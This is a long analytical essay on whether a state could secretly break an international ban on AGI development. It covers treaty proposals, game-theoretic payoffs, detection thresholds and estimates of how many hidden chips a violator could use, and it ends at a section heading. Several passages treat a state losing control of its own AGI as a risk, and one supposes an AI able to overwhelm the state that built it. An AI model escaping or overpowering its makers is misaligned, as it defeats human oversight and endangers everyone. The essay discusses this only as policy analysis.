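# Secret violation of an AI development ban, and whether the first state to build AGI would gain an insurmountable advantage

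## The argument and the kind of ban it is aimed at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Some researchers want states to agree not to build it, at least for some years, chiefly because they fear it would lead to superintelligence, which its makers might not be able to control. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A common objection is that even if the danger is real, a ban would not help, because one state could join it, secretly build AGI while the others complied, and use it to gain military and industrial power that no rival could match. Joining a ban and secretly breaking it is covert defection, and the state that does so is the violator.

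No ban on AGI development exists, so the objection can only apply to proposals. Much depends on which proposal is meant, since "a ban on AGI" may mean anything from a cap on the largest computations to the end of a whole field of research. Two groups have worked out their proposals in enough detail to argue about.

### What a ban would forbid

Both proposals start with the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Training is a long computation that adjusts the numbers inside an AI model until it performs well, and larger computations have generally produced more capable models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

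In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty text with commentary. The treaty would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and supervision from an international body, and smaller ones would need neither. Existing models could keep running, but any further training of them would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. These limits would constrain developers immediately, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum for a new run.

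A ceiling on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft requires every sizeable group of chips to be kept in a monitored facility and sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The unit is used to compare stocks of different chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform some 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and four years at half speed. A violator who wants to train a model sooner has to hide many more chips or find a training method that needs less computation.

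The possibility of such a method explains the most contentious part of the draft, its limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three years under the ban, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the ban began. So the draft outlaws research that advances frontier AI. It also outlaws research that would undermine verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, but self-driving cars and other narrow applications stay legal. The declared target is superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research, and they are prepared for it to last decades.

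*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is a year-by-year story of how the United States and China might get through the period safely. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Its core is a "verified slowdown", a phrase that Axios' *First look* quotes from the text. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, sets out the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones (the group expects to trace 98.5 percent of them), and move them all into data centres that both sides audit. An unofficial digest, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, adds that all new training stops at first, then resumes under a common ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies disclose their algorithms but not their model weights,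 the trained numbers that make up a finished system. Around 2035 the ceiling reaches the level of the best human experts, and it stays there until 2040 while AIs of that level work on making their successors safe.

Plan A also restricts what anyone may do with the AI. Industrial growth driven by AI has to take place in special zones that all parties monitor. Alexander's reason is that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the ratio between them would be nine times as large after ten years. A state could therefore, in principle, gain a crushing lead without breaking any rule about training.

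Under the MIRI draft, other states would have nothing close to AGI, so a state that secretly built it would have no competitor. Under Plan A, other states would have expert-level AI from the mid-2030s, so a secret AGI would give the violator much less of an advantage, and it would need superintelligence to gain a large lead. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban that holds everyone far below AGI, although a violator of such a ban would also start further from AGI.

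### The objection as a chain

Set out in full, the objection has six steps.

1. A state that has joined the ban has a motive to cheat.
2. A hidden project, using the chips and people it can conceal, can reach AGI.
3. No other party finds the project in time.
4. AGI gives the violator power that grows fast, through quicker research, better weapons and factories that need little human labour.
5. That power amounts to a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals if it chooses.
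6. No other state can respond effectively before the violator has that lead.

The argument works only if all six hold. For example, a state that wants to cheat but cannot hide enough chips is not a threat. A state that builds AGI in secret may grow rich without being able to dictate to its rivals if their missile submarines are still safe at sea.

A story can be improbable even if each step in it sounds plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has a probability of 0.7. If the steps were independent, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. At 0.9 for each step it would be 53 percent, and at 0.5 less than 2 percent.

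The steps are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each figure is the probability that a step holds given that all the earlier ones do. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds. In one, hiding an AI project is easy and AGI pays off quickly, and every step has a probability of 0.95. In the other, every step has a probability of 0.45. Each step's average probability is still 0.7, but the chance that all six hold is about 37 percent, roughly three times the result of multiplying the averages.

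A much more efficient training method could plausibly cause this kind of clustering. It would let a hidden project use fewer chips, which would make the project harder to find and may let it finish sooner, leaving others less time to act. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a similar point, that if both governments had an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, each could run it without the other knowing. Other connections work against the violator. A bigger project reaches AGI faster but is easier to spot, and a government that expects to be discovered has less reason to begin.

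However the steps depend on one another, the whole chain can never be more probable than its least probable step, so a critic of the objection needs to show only that one step is improbable. A critic can't settle the matter by multiplying six doubts together, because the steps may not be independent. A low total probability wouldn't settle the policy question either. Most governments would go to great lengths to avoid a one-in-ten chance of living under a rival's dictation, but they would have to weigh that risk against the risks of having no ban.

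### Where the argument comes from

The argument is older than AI research. In 1946 the United Nations took up the international control of atomic energy. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US State Department that spring, held that a promise not to make bombs, enforced only by inspectors, would break down under mutual suspicion. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, so that if a state seized a plant, others would know well before it had a weapon. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted first to prohibit atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had, and the negotiations failed.

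Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described a general form of this worry in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", a 1962 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Countries that scrap their weapons still know how to make them. A crisis in a disarmed world could therefore start a race to rearm, and whoever rearmed first would gain the most, since even a few nuclear weapons give a large advantage over an opponent who has none. Schelling thought the stability of disarmament would depend on whether a country could win by getting a head start in rearming, and that governments could arrange their capacity to rearm so that it could not.

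Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), which made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term. He asked whether a single project could get so far ahead of the rest that it could take control of the world. The answer depended largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence. If this took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the next one started; if it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. A ban that stops everyone except the violator would widen the gap between the leading project and the rest, though Bostrom was not writing about treaties in particular.

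### One set of premises, three conclusions

People who accept every step of the argument still disagree about what to do. One conclusion is to build AGI first. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued along these lines in November 2026, when he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was talking about open competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, working openly. A violator of a joint ban would have to do the same work in secret, with whatever resources it could conceal. The case for building first also assumes that the winner can control what it builds, and it gives every rival an equally good reason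 to race.

Scher and colleagues conclude that the parties need stricter verification. They list covert state projects among the ways their agreement could fail, and they foresee leaders weighing that risk against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They would give inspectors physical access and track down existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number that escape monitoring. They also consider having states dismantle the chips and the industry that makes them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild what it required. They decided against this to keep the benefits of present-day AI, knowingly accepting a shorter warning.

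Plan A draws a third conclusion from the same fear, that the ban should be temporary. A hidden project using chips that inspectors never find could eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates this would take upwards of a decade. Treaties also break down over time. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before the last one lapsed in 2026. Plan A therefore argues for using the years of agreement to develop more capable AI under supervision and solve the safety problems before the deal collapses or a violator catches up.

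In Plan A, then, the danger of a secret project becomes a reason to go faster, but the supervised data centres that the plan would build could speed up a renewed race if the agreement broke down. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts this in a supplement described in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. He says building the data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable, and the parties can count on destroying the compute if the deal ends. Scher and colleagues object to any short halt, arguing that nobody knows how hard the safety problems are and that five years might not be enough. The AI Futures Project regards a longer stop, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative. Its choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how long a deal between Washington and Beijing could last, and on whether more capable AIs early in the deal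 would help with safety or only add to the danger.

### Governments in late 2026

By late November 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had announced any joint limit on how capable an AI its developers may build, but they had begun to talk. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Within days the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in parallel texts reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists Bessent's aims for the November talks: to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen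 on 19 November they agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump said that they would also draw up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report neither their content nor a timetable. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

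## Why a state might cheat, and what would deter it

Whether a state expects to gain by cheating on a ban depends partly on what it thinks the other parties are doing. Game theorists analyse such choices by writing down what each side gets from every combination of moves. Most of their work on AI considers two states, usually the United States and China, which either race to build advanced AI or hold back. Under a ban, the corresponding options are to cheat in secret or to comply.

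### Two games

People who disagree about the motive to cheat usually assume different payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs they think advocates of racing assume, in order to reject that view. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give payoffs for a race to superintelligence that they think are more accurate. The table shows one state's payoffs in each version; the other state's payoffs mirror these.

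| This state | The other state | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (prisoner's dilemma) | Katzke and Futerman (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | 3 | 10 |
| Cheats | Complies | 4 | 2 |
| Complies | Cheats | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats | Cheats | 2 | 1 |

With the first set of numbers, a state does better by cheating whatever the other state does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 2 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both states therefore cheat and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a ban can survive only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

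With the second set, each state prefers to comply if the other does (10 against 2) and cheats only if the other cheats (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for smaller game when they doubt one another. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. (Their printed table matches their description only if the second player's payoff comes first in the two uneven cells, and the column above follows that reading.)

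In a stag hunt, a state does better by complying only if its rival is likely enough to comply too. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, if the rival complies with probability p, complying is worth 10p and cheating is worth 2p + (1 − p), so complying is better when p is above one ninth. This is what they mean when they say that "verification could be far from perfect". But the threshold is this low because they chose a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. With a payoff of 2.5, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a state would have to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival before it complied.

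### How good detection has to be

Suppose that the pessimists are right and that cheating pays if nobody notices. Let q be the chance that another party discovers the violation in time to answer it, B the violator's gain if nobody does, and L its loss if somebody does. Complying counts as zero. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − q)B − qL, which is negative when

q > B/(B + L).

With B = 9 and L = 1, q has to exceed 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, as are those that follow, since nobody has measured either quantity. Only the ratio matters. If the prize were 99 times the penalty, q would have to exceed 0.99, so the larger the prize, the better the detection has to be. (Whether B is really so large depends on whether a lead in AGI would be decisive.)

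The probability of discovery, q, includes only discoveries made early enough to act on. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of eventually noticing a project, and an 80 percent chance of still having time to act when they do, q is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76.

The penalty for cheating deserves as much attention as inspections. Raising the penalty L from 1 to 9 cuts the required probability of detection q from 0.9 to 0.5. If the only consequence of discovery is that the agreement ends, L may be close to zero or even negative, because the violator returns to an open race with a head start. Other states would have to threaten a further penalty, such as sanctions or attacks on the violator's data centres, and the violator would have to believe the threat. States could also reduce B, the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes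 comparing agreements by how much the first state to break one would improve its chance of winning the race, and treats the agreement with the smallest improvement as the most stable.

### When the violator's own AGI is dangerous

So far the calculation leaves out the reason for having a ban. Let m be the chance that the violator loses control of its own AGI, and X what that would cost the violator itself. An undiscovered violation is now worth (1 − m)B − mX, and deterrence requires

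qL > (1 − q)[(1 − m)B − mX].

If B = 9, L = 1 and X = 20, the required q falls as follows.

| Chance of losing control (m) | Value of an undiscovered violation | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| above 0.31 | negative | no detection needed |

The last row begins at m = B/(B + X), here 9/29, or about 31 percent. Beyond that point a state gains nothing by cheating even if nobody ever finds out, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. The amount of monitoring needed falls steeply just before that point. A government that puts the danger at 20 percent needs close monitoring, while one that puts it at 30 percent needs very little, but nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of an AGI to within ten percentage points.

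*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, puts the boundary in the same place. It argues that if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of losing control is enough to make the game a stag hunt. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above half, because a state can't retaliate if its rival secretly builds a controllable AGI. According to the post, how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the boundary, because the boundary concerns a state whose rival is complying.

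That is correct, but how bad it would be to lose affects how much trust a state needs in a stag hunt. The post assumes that each state has an even chance if both race and that losing costs as much as winning gains. On those assumptions, and with the same B and X as above, a state should comply only if it thinks the probability that its rival is complying is above (1 − m)B/(mX). That threshold is 84 percent at m = 0.35 and 45 percent at m = 0.5. A stag hunt can therefore require nearly as much verification as a prisoner's dilemma, so Ash's worry still has some force.

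### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a stag hunt because the reasons people give for racing are also reasons to expect a race to end badly. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

A nuclear-armed state that saw a rival's AI project about to free the rival from nuclear deterrence would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyber operations or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. If better security stopped rivals from keeping pace by stealing the leading state's work, they would have more reason to strike.

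Loss of control also becomes a greater danger, because an AI able to overwhelm every army could overwhelm the state that made it. Katzke and Futerman also think an AI would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it the same superiority over their own country's institutions that the country had over other states. That would make a coup much easier, so an American project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it.

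The best reply is that states will not attack a project they do not know about, so the danger of war deters a covert violator only to the extent that it expects discovery. In the inequality, the danger of war is part of L, which counts for little when q is small. Katzke and Futerman consider this exception but dismiss it because they think a state could not hide the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Their argument from war therefore depends on good detection, but the objection to a ban is based on detection being poor. The danger of a coup may not deter leaders who expect to hold the new power themselves.

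The remaining possible deterrent is the risk of losing control, but even a risk that is far from negligible may not be enough. In the table above, a state facing a 10 percent chance of losing control still does better by cheating unless q exceeds 0.86. This contradicts Katzke and Futerman's claim that a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

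One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows why a state might build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to develop it and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it regards as just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would therefore build the system. Katzke and Futerman propose making each state more confident that the other will hold back. In their example this would work, because the same government would hold back if verification brought the 20 percent below 10. The trap they describe is a good argument against an open race, but a much weaker one against a project that its owners expect to hide.

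### Models of the race

Other researchers have modelled the race in more detail, though most study open competition in which nobody has promised to stop. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) is the usual starting point. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, describe it as a study of how capability, enmity between teams and uncertainty about rivals affect how much care each team takes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also examine how uncertainty about capabilities affects investment in safety. "Racing to the Precipice" finds that teams which know a lot about their rivals' progress may skimp on safety, making disaster more likely. If this finding carries over to a ban, inspectors ought to establish whether a state is complying without revealing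 how quickly it could reach AGI if it stopped complying.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and ask whether each will pursue it at a normal or accelerated pace. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model could create conditions for cooperation.

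*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a situation closer to a ban, since states can pause. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about who would win, the paper's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage over the loser is 0.7 instead of 1, the stag hunt begins at 0.8 instead of 1.6.

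Those thresholds look encouraging for a ban, but they depend on the model's assumption that when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, safely, so each of two evenly matched states keeps a 50% chance of winning. A ban that lasted for decades would give them much less to gain from pausing, and a catastrophe would have to be more harmful for pausing to remain the better choice. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

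The same formulas suggest that the trailing state is likelier to cheat, because it expected to lose anyway and so gives up less by abandoning the pause. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 73 percent of the time when both pause. The leader prefers to match its rival's pause once C exceeds about 0.4, but the trailing state does so only once C exceeds about 2.8.

Unlike these models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) accounts for delay in finding out what a rival has done. It models two firms whose AI can run ahead of safety research and cause a disaster that ruins both. In one version, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. When the risk is high, the firms can keep to a safe pace however long the lag. When the risk is moderate, they can do so only if the lag is short enough. When the risk is low, they cannot do so with any lag, however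 short.

The low-risk result is more pessimistic than the inequality above, in which a high enough q always deters cheating, because the penalties differ. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only penalty for a firm that breaks the pace is that its rival starts racing too, which the firm does not mind much if the risk is low. They think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, quick detection alone would not deter a government that thought AGI fairly safe, and the other parties would need a penalty worse than the end of the agreement.

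### Whether frightened governments would still cheat

Some supporters of a ban argue that any government willing to limit its AI industry and admit foreign inspectors would be too frightened of AI to want a covert project of its own. In the terms used above, a ban would be agreed only when both governments put m beyond the point where cheating is worthwhile, and the chain would then fail at its first step. Roussel and colleagues offer some evidence that fear is growing. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and later that year 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. But such gestures require little of a government, and they do not show that any government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

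Sceptics reply that a secret edge would tempt even a frightened government. A catastrophe would harm everyone, while only the violator would gain the advantage, so each party would like to be slightly above whatever ceiling they had agreed on. If they feared AI more, they would set a lower ceiling, but each would still want to exceed it slightly. This is a good reason to expect small violations, but a weaker reason to expect one that brings a decisive advantage. A state that goes slightly past a low ceiling, such as the one in the MIRI draft, gets a somewhat better model, which is far short of a decisive advantage. To gain that, it would have to go on to AGI or beyond, where its own fears of catastrophe would apply in full.

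*Racing to Ruin* (2026), which also models competing firms, finds that if the danger persists even after firms stop, a severe but constant risk does not end the race. A higher level of risk prolongs it, because firms that may be ruined anyway have less to protect. Only the extra risk from going further deters them. Similarly, a government convinced that somebody will build a dangerous AGI anyway could be terrified and still see little added danger in its own project.

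Leaders may also judge the danger differently from the people who drafted the treaty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's leaders could fully understand the risks and still put sovereignty, military modernisation and the Party's control first. Karl Mueller stresses in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. B, X and m are therefore the beliefs of a few leaders, and other states can only guess at them.

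A government that privately thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous has good reason to sign a ban, because a secret project is worth most when everyone else has stopped. Its signature therefore does not reveal those beliefs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of Plan A, points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and much other manufacturing, and may not regard a lag of some eight months in AI as a threat. A government with that view has little reason to cheat, but also little reason to join. A member of the Plan A team replied that whichever party is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds imply that this party would also have more reason to break the deal.

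Finally, a government might cheat without wanting the prize at all, because it fears that its rival is already cheating. Let r be the chance that the rival's secret project will succeed if nothing forestalls it, and D the loss that its success would bring. If an undiscovered project of one's own would forestall it, rD joins the gains from cheating, and deterrence requires

qL > (1 − q)[(1 − m)B − mX + rD].

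With m = 0.2, r = 0.1 and D = 20, which makes defeat as bad as losing control, the required q rises from 0.76 to 0.84. The value of m above which a state needs no watching rises from 0.31 to 0.38. If B is zero and the two disasters are equally bad, an undiscovered project is worthwhile whenever r is greater than m, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, where r is 20 percent and m is 10 percent.

Fear of AI thus discourages cheating while fear of the rival encourages it, and a government can feel both strongly. Verification affects fear of the rival as well as the temptation of the prize. A state that is good at finding hidden projects can keep its own r low, and if its rival knows this, the rival faces a higher q.

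## What a hidden project could build, and how soon

A government that secretly violates a ban has to build AGI with resources it can hide. It needs chips, researchers and algorithms, and starting from an existing model would save time. Most estimates of what a hidden project could do begin with chips because they are the easiest of these to count.

### How many chips could disappear

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, estimated that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough for governments to declare. A violator would have to use the rest, or chips it had hidden before the ban took effect.

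A researcher at MIRI guesses that inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stresses that nobody knows. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that hardware would cost $300 million to $16 billion, which a large state could afford. Some of it might be modified gaming chips bought in bulk, though the researcher thinks such large purchases would be easy to notice.

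Plan A's figures look inconsistent at first. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander has inspectors trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent untraced. But according to one of the authors in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, the covert Chinese project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide, which is only 0.25 percent.

Plan A's supplement on covert projects partly explains the gap. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, would obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's 1.5 percent is just above the top of that range, and the branch uses a figure near the bottom. The supplement's median, before accounting for the chance of detection, is 1.5 million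 H100-equivalents, three times what the branch assumes.

The percentages also refer to different totals. Alexander applies his once to all existing chips and once to China's, whereas the supplement's is a share of the world's stock. If China owned, for example, a tenth of 200 million H100-equivalents, hiding 1.5 percent of its own chips would give it 300,000, while hiding 1.4 percent of the world's would give it 2.8 million. That would be one in seven of its chips, a far bigger operation to conceal.

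A fixed share also amounts to more hidden chips the later a ban begins, because the world's stock is growing. Once a ban is in force, the hidden stock should shrink because, as MIRI notes, chips burn out with use and a violator would struggle to make new ones in secret. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them. China has its own chip industry, but inspectors would monitor its factories under either proposal.

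### From chips to training runs

In a large training run, a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips. If an H100 averages 40 percent of its maximum speed, a common assumption, it performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and 100,000 of them perform 1.25 × 10²⁷.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. This was among the largest published estimates at the time. The table shows how long hidden stocks of different sizes would take to match that training run, and to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

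| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (MIRI's low guess) | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 500,000 (MIRI's high guess; Plan A branch) | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 hours | 1 month |
| 1.5 million (Plan A supplement's median) | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | half an hour | 10 days |

Even the smallest of these stocks would let a violator far exceed the treaty's ceiling, and a mid-sized one could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 within months. These figures somewhat overstate what a violator could do, because they assume that all the chips work on one training run, as if they were in a single building, and that none are used for the experiments researchers need to decide which run is worth doing.

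But Grok 4 was not an AGI, and nobody knows how much computation an AGI would take. If it took 10²⁹ FLOP, a violator with 100,000 chips would need 80 years at constant efficiency. Developers' complaints suggest that chip shortages matter. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, said his company had never lacked money and its problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

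### Waiting for better algorithms

A project that cannot get more chips can still try to need fewer. If better algorithms divide the computation required by g each year, the time until a run becomes affordable is

t = ln(needed/available)/ln(g),

where "available" is the computation that the project can devote to one run. The table gives t in years.

| Shortfall (needed/available) | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
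|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 37.9 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

These times cover only the wait before the run starts. If "available" computation means what the project can perform in a year, the run adds another year, so a project with a hundredfold shortfall finishes after 5.2 years at a threefold annual gain and after 12.4 years at a 1.5-fold gain.

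The rate of improvement matters more than the number of chips. Suppose inspectors found nine-tenths of a hidden stock and the project continued with the rest. Its computing shortfall would be ten times as large, but if research made AI development three times as efficient each year, the loss would delay the project by only about two years, compared with almost six if the annual gain were 1.5-fold. Taking chips away from a violator therefore causes a much longer delay if research has also slowed down.

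The threefold gain that Scher and colleagues cite is close to the best-known measurement. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The uncertainty about the past rate alone covers much of the table, and those measurements come from a period of open competition and rapidly growing computing budgets. Under a ban, the rate would depend on who was still doing research and who could read it.

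### Researchers, and what they may publish

The MIRI researcher thinks the draft treaty's ban on frontier AI research could work because frontier progress depends on few people. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total, and the group critical to that progress may number in the hundreds. The researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped, frontier algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. If that means three years of work would yield what one year yields now, an annual gain of 3 times would fall to about 1.44 times, and closing a hundredfold gap would take 12.6 years instead of 4.2.

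The figure is a gut estimate, as its author says, and it assumes that the 500 have stopped. A violator would try to hire some of them. But a government could hardly recruit several hundred of the best-known people in the field without anyone noticing, and there might be too few of its own nationals among them.

A hidden project's researchers could still develop many new ideas with few chips. In a paper that MIRI cites, about two-thirds of the recent innovations examined needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and a similar proportion needed less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments, in both cases below the draft treaty's thresholds. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so the project would also have to test them at scale. MIRI proposes that inspectors check the code of every declared training run above 10²² FLOP against a list of approved techniques. A violator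 would then have to run its large tests on hidden chips, leaving fewer of those chips for its other work.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their research. This is meant to slow research down, because companies have less reason to fund discoveries they cannot keep to themselves. Plan A also calls for regulators to steer developers towards using more chips instead of cleverer methods. Inspectors can control where chips are kept, but a secret laboratory in any country can obtain an algorithm as soon as it is published.

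Critics doubt that publication will discourage anyone much. Researchers like to publish, and some companies used to allow it in order to recruit them. According to a comment in the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of Plan A's authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter there expects national regulators to be too slow and distracted to reduce the pace by more than half. If he is right, a threefold annual gain would still be at least 1.73-fold, and a covert project that reads the published papers would close a hundredfold gap within 8.4 years.

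A research ban leaves the violator to make its own discoveries but also leaves other states knowing less about what has become possible, whereas open research keeps everyone informed, including the violator. Kokotajlo says in Rodriguez and Cox's interview that Chinese AI progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. If that dependence continued, a Chinese project would slow considerably if it were cut off from new American work, and would slow less under Plan A.

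Chip wear would slow the violator at any rate of research. One commenter on Plan A believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, although MIRI knows of no good estimate. Suppose half of the project's chips fail in five years and it can't replace them. Its computing power then falls by 13 percent a year. At a 1.5-fold annual gain from research, closing a hundredfold shortfall would take 17 years instead of 11.4. At a 1.2-fold gain it would take over a century, while at a threefold gain wear would add only about seven months. The violator could limit wear by keeping most of its chips switched off until it needed them, but it couldn't use those chips for research in the meantime.

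### Models that survive the ban

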